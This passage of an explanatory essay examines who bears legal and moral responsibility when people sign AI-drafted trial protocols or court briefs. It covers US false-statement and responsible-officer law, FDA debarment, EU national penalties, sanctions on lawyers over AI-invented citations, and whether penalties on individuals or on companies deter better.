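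The company bears the cost of a clinical hold. Six months on hold may hurt a small company with a single drug more than any fine, and its directors will probably ask who signed. The signatory's employer then decides what happens to her.

### False statements to the US government

The federal law *18 U.S. Code § 1001* makes it a crime to lie "knowingly and willfully" to the government about something material, meaning it could influence the government's decision. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The first pharmacologist has not broken this law, even if 28 days is badly wrong, because she believed what she signed.

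The second signer's legal position depends on the words above her signature. She doesn't make a false statement by approving Section 6 without reading it, but she knowingly makes one if she signs that she has read all of it. If that statement stays in the sponsor's files, a prosecutor would also have to argue that it concerned a matter within the government's jurisdiction. That argument isn't far-fetched, because FDA can inspect those files.

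Investigators are more clearly exposed to penalties, because the FDA form they sign has them affirm that they have read the investigator's brochure. An investigator who signs without reading it has made a false statement, even if the protocol has no flaws. Prosecutors would probably give priority to cases of forged data, but the offence doesn't require that anyone was harmed.

A signatory can't always protect herself by avoiding the facts. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court said that wilful blindness counts as knowledge when a person believes that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. An executive might meet that test if she learned that the AI tool had invented an animal study in one draft and then told her staff not to send her the references for the next. An executive who was merely too busy to check them probably wouldn't.

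The specimen attestation would therefore expose the second pharmacologist to a criminal charge that a signature alone wouldn't, while leaving the first no worse off, which seems right.

### Responsible corporate officers

Executives can also commit a crime under US drug law without lying or knowing that anything was wrong. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park had left sanitation to subordinates he considered dependable. The trial judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

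The prosecution has to show that the company violated the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and that the executive failed to use his authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. If he produces some evidence that he was powerless to do either, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he wasn't. Park's reliance on his subordinates was a weak defence because FDA had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where largely the same people were in charge. The three dissenting justices accepted a standard close to negligence but thought the trial judge had left the jury to guess what "responsible" meant.

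Under this doctrine, liability depends more on a person's job than on her signature. A vice president who could have ordered a proper review might be exposed even if a subordinate signed the protocol, while a junior pharmacologist with no power to delay the trial might have a good defence. A sponsor that tests its reviewers by planting errors in old protocols, and finds that they miss half, has received a warning much like FDA's letter to Park. If its executives then do nothing, they will find it harder to claim that they reasonably trusted the reviewers.

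But there has to be a violation first, and the Act doesn't list a poor dose rule as one. It does prohibit shipping an unapproved drug outside the conditions for trials and failing to keep required trial records, so a prosecutor would have to connect the protocol to a violation like these. Establishing a violation is much easier in manufacturing, the subject of the Purolea letter, because the Act treats a drug made in breach of manufacturing rules as adulterated.

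The closest case to a drug trial involved the device company Synthes, whose subsidiary Norian tested a bone cement on spine patients without FDA's permission. Three patients died during surgery. Four executives pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and in late 2011 a judge sentenced them to between five and nine months in prison. The case shows that the penalty can be much worse than a $50 fine. But prosecutors accused these executives of taking part in a plan to bypass FDA, so the case gives little reason to expect prison for an honest oversight.

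### Disqualification, debarment and professional discipline

FDA can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the trial regulations or submits false information. It must first offer the investigator a chance to explain and then a hearing. A disqualified investigator can't receive experimental drugs. An investigator doesn't break the regulations just by following an approved protocol that contains a bad dose rule.

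No equivalent procedure exists for a sponsor's signatory, but the rule does cover people who are both sponsor and investigator, such as a university doctor who sponsors her own trial. If she repeatedly skipped duties the regulations gave her, she couldn't excuse herself by saying an LLM had told her they didn't apply.

Debarment can apply to anyone in the industry. A debarred person can't work in any capacity for a company that has an approved drug or has applied for approval, which ends most careers in drug development. FDA must permanently debar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with developing or regulating a drug. Lying in a trial document could be such a felony.

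FDA can also debar a person for up to five years for a related misdemeanour if it decides that the conduct undermined drug regulation. A responsible-officer conviction is normally a misdemeanour, so its consequences can be much heavier than the sentence. In 2007, three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours of this kind over the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. The government excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years. In 2012, an appeals court agreed that the government had the power to exclude them but found that it hadn't properly justified the length of the exclusion.

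Professional discipline depends on whether the signatory belongs to a regulated profession. Britain's General Medical Council, for example, requires doctors to take reasonable steps to check that the information they give professionally is accurate. A physician who signed a dosing section without reading it would struggle to show that she had done so, while one who checked it and made a mistake would have a good defence. A statistician or a pharmacologist with a doctorate in science usually has no licence to practise that a regulator could take away.

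### What the EU leaves to national law

Under the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, a member state can require the sponsor to change a trial, suspend the trial or revoke its authorisation. Article 94 leaves penalties to each country, but they must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and must cover breaches of the rules on participants' safety. The regulation also leaves criminal liability and compensation to national law.

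France and Germany differ on who can be guilty of a crime. German prosecutors can charge a person with causing injury or death through ordinary negligence, but they cannot charge a company, which faces administrative fines instead. French prosecutors can charge both. Since 2000, French law has required more than ordinary negligence to convict a person who contributed only indirectly to an injury. The court must find that she deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger she must have known about. A company can still be guilty of ordinary negligence in such cases.

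A protocol signatory is nearly always an indirect cause, since someone else gives the drug. In France, the first pharmacologist would probably avoid criminal liability even if her company didn't. The second could be liable if she knew that the drug might damage the liver and approved its dose rules without reading them. In Germany, prosecutors could consider charging both, but they would have to prove that each was careless and that her carelessness caused the injury. They might well fail to prove that the first was careless, and both could contest causation, which is also hard to prove in civil claims.

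### Lawyers who signed invented citations

The best-documented personal penalties for signing AI-written text involve lawyers who cited court decisions that a language model had invented. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". She can't delegate this duty, and good faith alone isn't a defence.

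In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent dispute in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers had signed two briefs. One contained eleven problems, including a case that didn't exist and quotations that weren't in the decisions cited. All five had broken Rule 11, but the judge set the penalties according to what each had done:

| Role | Conduct | Fine |
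|---|---|---|
| Main drafter | Used ChatGPT twice, checked nothing and didn't tell the others | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer | Never looked at the briefs | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Never looked at the briefs | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer who filed them | Read them but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
| Junior associate | Drafted other sections and made small edits | None |

(The $1,000 follows from the total of $12,000 reported in Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*)

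The two senior lawyers paid three times as much as the one who had read the briefs, though they had also shown no remorse, while he had apologised. The judge spared the associate because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". They hadn't asked or expected him to check the work of a colleague with 30 years' experience. The judge sympathised with the drafter, who had been caring for his dying mother and aunt, but said he could have asked his colleagues for help or the court for more time.

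The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI, and he and his senior colleague cited the ban in their defence. The judge found that a ban without training, enforcement or a way of checking citations wouldn't prevent a repeat, especially when the text came from a lawyer outside the firm. She ordered the lead lawyer, who also managed the firm, to introduce proper procedures and file a description of them. A sponsor that bans AI but hires a CRO to write its protocols has the same gap, because the text comes from outside the company.

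Another federal judge distinguished more sharply between a firm and its lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, lawyers at Butler Snow had filed motions with five citations invented by ChatGPT. The judge removed three of the lawyers from the case and made them send her order to their other clients, opponents and judges. She released two others and didn't sanction the firm, because it had "acted reasonably" to prevent the problem, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the judge thought a fine and reprimand weren't enough for the three lawyers because the firm had repeatedly warned its lawyers about AI.

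According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judge also held that Rule 11 didn't apply to those motions, which concerned the exchange of evidence, so she used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. FDA has no such general power over people who sign protocols and can use only the sanctions that the law gives it.

In a third case, *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), law firms had to pay about $31,000 over similar errors. So courts haven't settled on one way to divide the blame, but they agree that a lawyer must check AI-generated citations before signing.

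### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States.

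Not all of these entries are sanctions, and most of the US ones concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data for AI tools, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 116, about one in five, recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries with a meaningful dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Charlotin acknowledges that the list leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that no court discussed.

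The number of cases has roughly tripled in under ten months, despite the publicity about earlier fines. This is weak evidence that personal penalties haven't deterred lawyers much, since more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents are more alert to its mistakes. Without knowing how many filings involved AI, we can't tell whether the average lawyer has become more careful.

Some lawyers file invented quotations even after a warning. In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A pharmacologist who has an AI tool replace a doubtful number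 and doesn't check the new one runs the same risk.

### Why a bad dose rule is harder to punish

Anyone with a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, so a rule that punishes people for skipping that check places little burden on them. Opposing lawyers also have every reason to check.

Checking the 28 days against outside evidence takes far longer, and the pharmacologist could be careful and still get it wrong. Two good pharmacologists might also disagree about the right answer. No opponent is looking for the error, and it may never be discovered if the first few patients happen to tolerate the drug.

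Rule 11 lets lawyers argue that a court should change the law, as long as the argument isn't frivolous, but they can't support it with a case that doesn't exist. A similar distinction would work for protocols. It would be fair to hold a signatory responsible for citing an animal study that nobody ran, or an article that doesn't contain the number cited, because she could have checked the source. For the choice of observation period, it would be fairer to ask whether she took the care that a competent pharmacologist would have taken.

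The ban on delegation is also poorly suited to trial protocols. In *Lexos*, the judge treated blind reliance on another lawyer as a breach, which is reasonable when every signer can look up a case. An executive who approves a whole protocol has to rely on specialists, though she can still be held responsible for checking whether they did the work.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often wrongly blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

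A later prosecution fits her argument fairly well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about the drivers' tendency to trust the automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

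The driver was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed a job that required a person to sit for hours with almost nothing to do and then react within seconds. Uber could foresee that drivers would stop paying attention, and only Uber could have changed the system.

A protocol signatory usually has much more control than that. She has days instead of seconds, she can ask for the sources, and the trial can't start until she approves it. But she probably didn't choose the drafting tool, set the deadline or decide how many protocols to review each month. If a company gives her 120 pages on Friday afternoon for a trial that starts on Monday, her signature does little to protect participants, but it lets everyone else blame her if something goes wrong.

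The case of the five lawyers in Kansas shows that Elish's argument applies to some signatories and not others. The junior associate was close to being a crumple zone, as the judge recognized. The two senior lawyers were not victims of the technology, because they had the skill and authority to read the briefs or keep their names off them.

### When personal blame is fair

The best argument for naming one person is that it gives her a clear duty and a reason to refuse to sign. She can tell an impatient project leader that she is the one who has to answer for the protocol. A participant's family may also want a person to explain what happened, which a fine paid by the company doesn't provide. It is less certain that being named makes people more careful, because the evidence from auditors and journal reviewers is mixed.

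Personal blame seems fair if the signatory had what she needed and didn't use it. She needs enough time for the review, the expertise to judge the section, the sources and a list of what AI proposed, and the power to stop the protocol. The company controls most of these. If it gives her an afternoon for two days' work, whoever set the deadline deserves more of the blame for a missed error than she does.

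A lack of time or expertise doesn't always excuse a signer. If she had only an afternoon and signed a statement that she had opened every source when she hadn't, she lied, and the deadline doesn't justify the lie. She could have stated which sources she had checked. Similarly, a physician who knows she can't judge a cancer trial's dose rule should say so before signing. She has a better excuse if her employer assured her that a pharmacologist had checked the rule.

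Information will probably become the hardest condition to meet as tools do more of the work. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, worries about systems that offer to do a legal job from start to finish. He says mistakes happen when these systems hide the middle steps. A pharmacologist who receives a finished dosing section can't see which studies the tool considered and rejected. Blaming her for the dose makes sense only if she can find this out or work out the dose herself.

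It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether someone had the power to refuse. Almost anyone is formally allowed to decline to sign. A managing partner can do so without much trouble, but a junior employee may have seen a colleague punished for trying.

### Whether penalties on companies deter better

Since the company chooses the tool and the deadline, penalties on the company influence the decisions that matter most. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in 1993, reasoning that a company that has to pay for the harm its employees cause has a reason to supervise them properly and can discipline the careless ones itself. But the worst a company can usually do is dismiss an employee, so Polinsky and Shavell argued that the state should sometimes punish individuals too.

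Penalties on companies also have to be large, because authorities don't detect every violation. If skipping a review causes €3 million of harm on average and authorities catch one case in ten, the fine has to be €30 million for the expected cost to match the harm. A large drug company could pay that, but a small one would become insolvent, as TeGenero did after its trial went wrong, and its managers know this beforehand. The threat of debarment or prison still deters people whose company has no money.

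Large companies may treat fines as an ordinary cost of business. In *Park*, the Supreme Court noted that Congress hadn't wanted the drug law's penalties to become a "license fee" for illegal conduct. Punishing executives avoids that problem, but it can also frighten honest people. If a pharmacologist could lose her career for a reasonable mistake, she might refuse to review difficult trials, or keep quiet about an error she discovers after signing, even though participants are safer if she reports it at once.

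The company should probably be held responsible for the error, even if it can't identify one careless employee, and the individual for what she claimed to have done. The first pharmacologist would then have no reason to fear telling FDA that 28 days was wrong, while the second would face a penalty for stating that she had read a section she hadn't opened.

An executive who sets an impossible deadline but signs nothing could still escape liability. Courts can hold her liable under the responsible-officer doctrine because it depends on her authority, but only if prosecutors first show that the company violated the Act, and a badly designed protocol may not amount to a violation.
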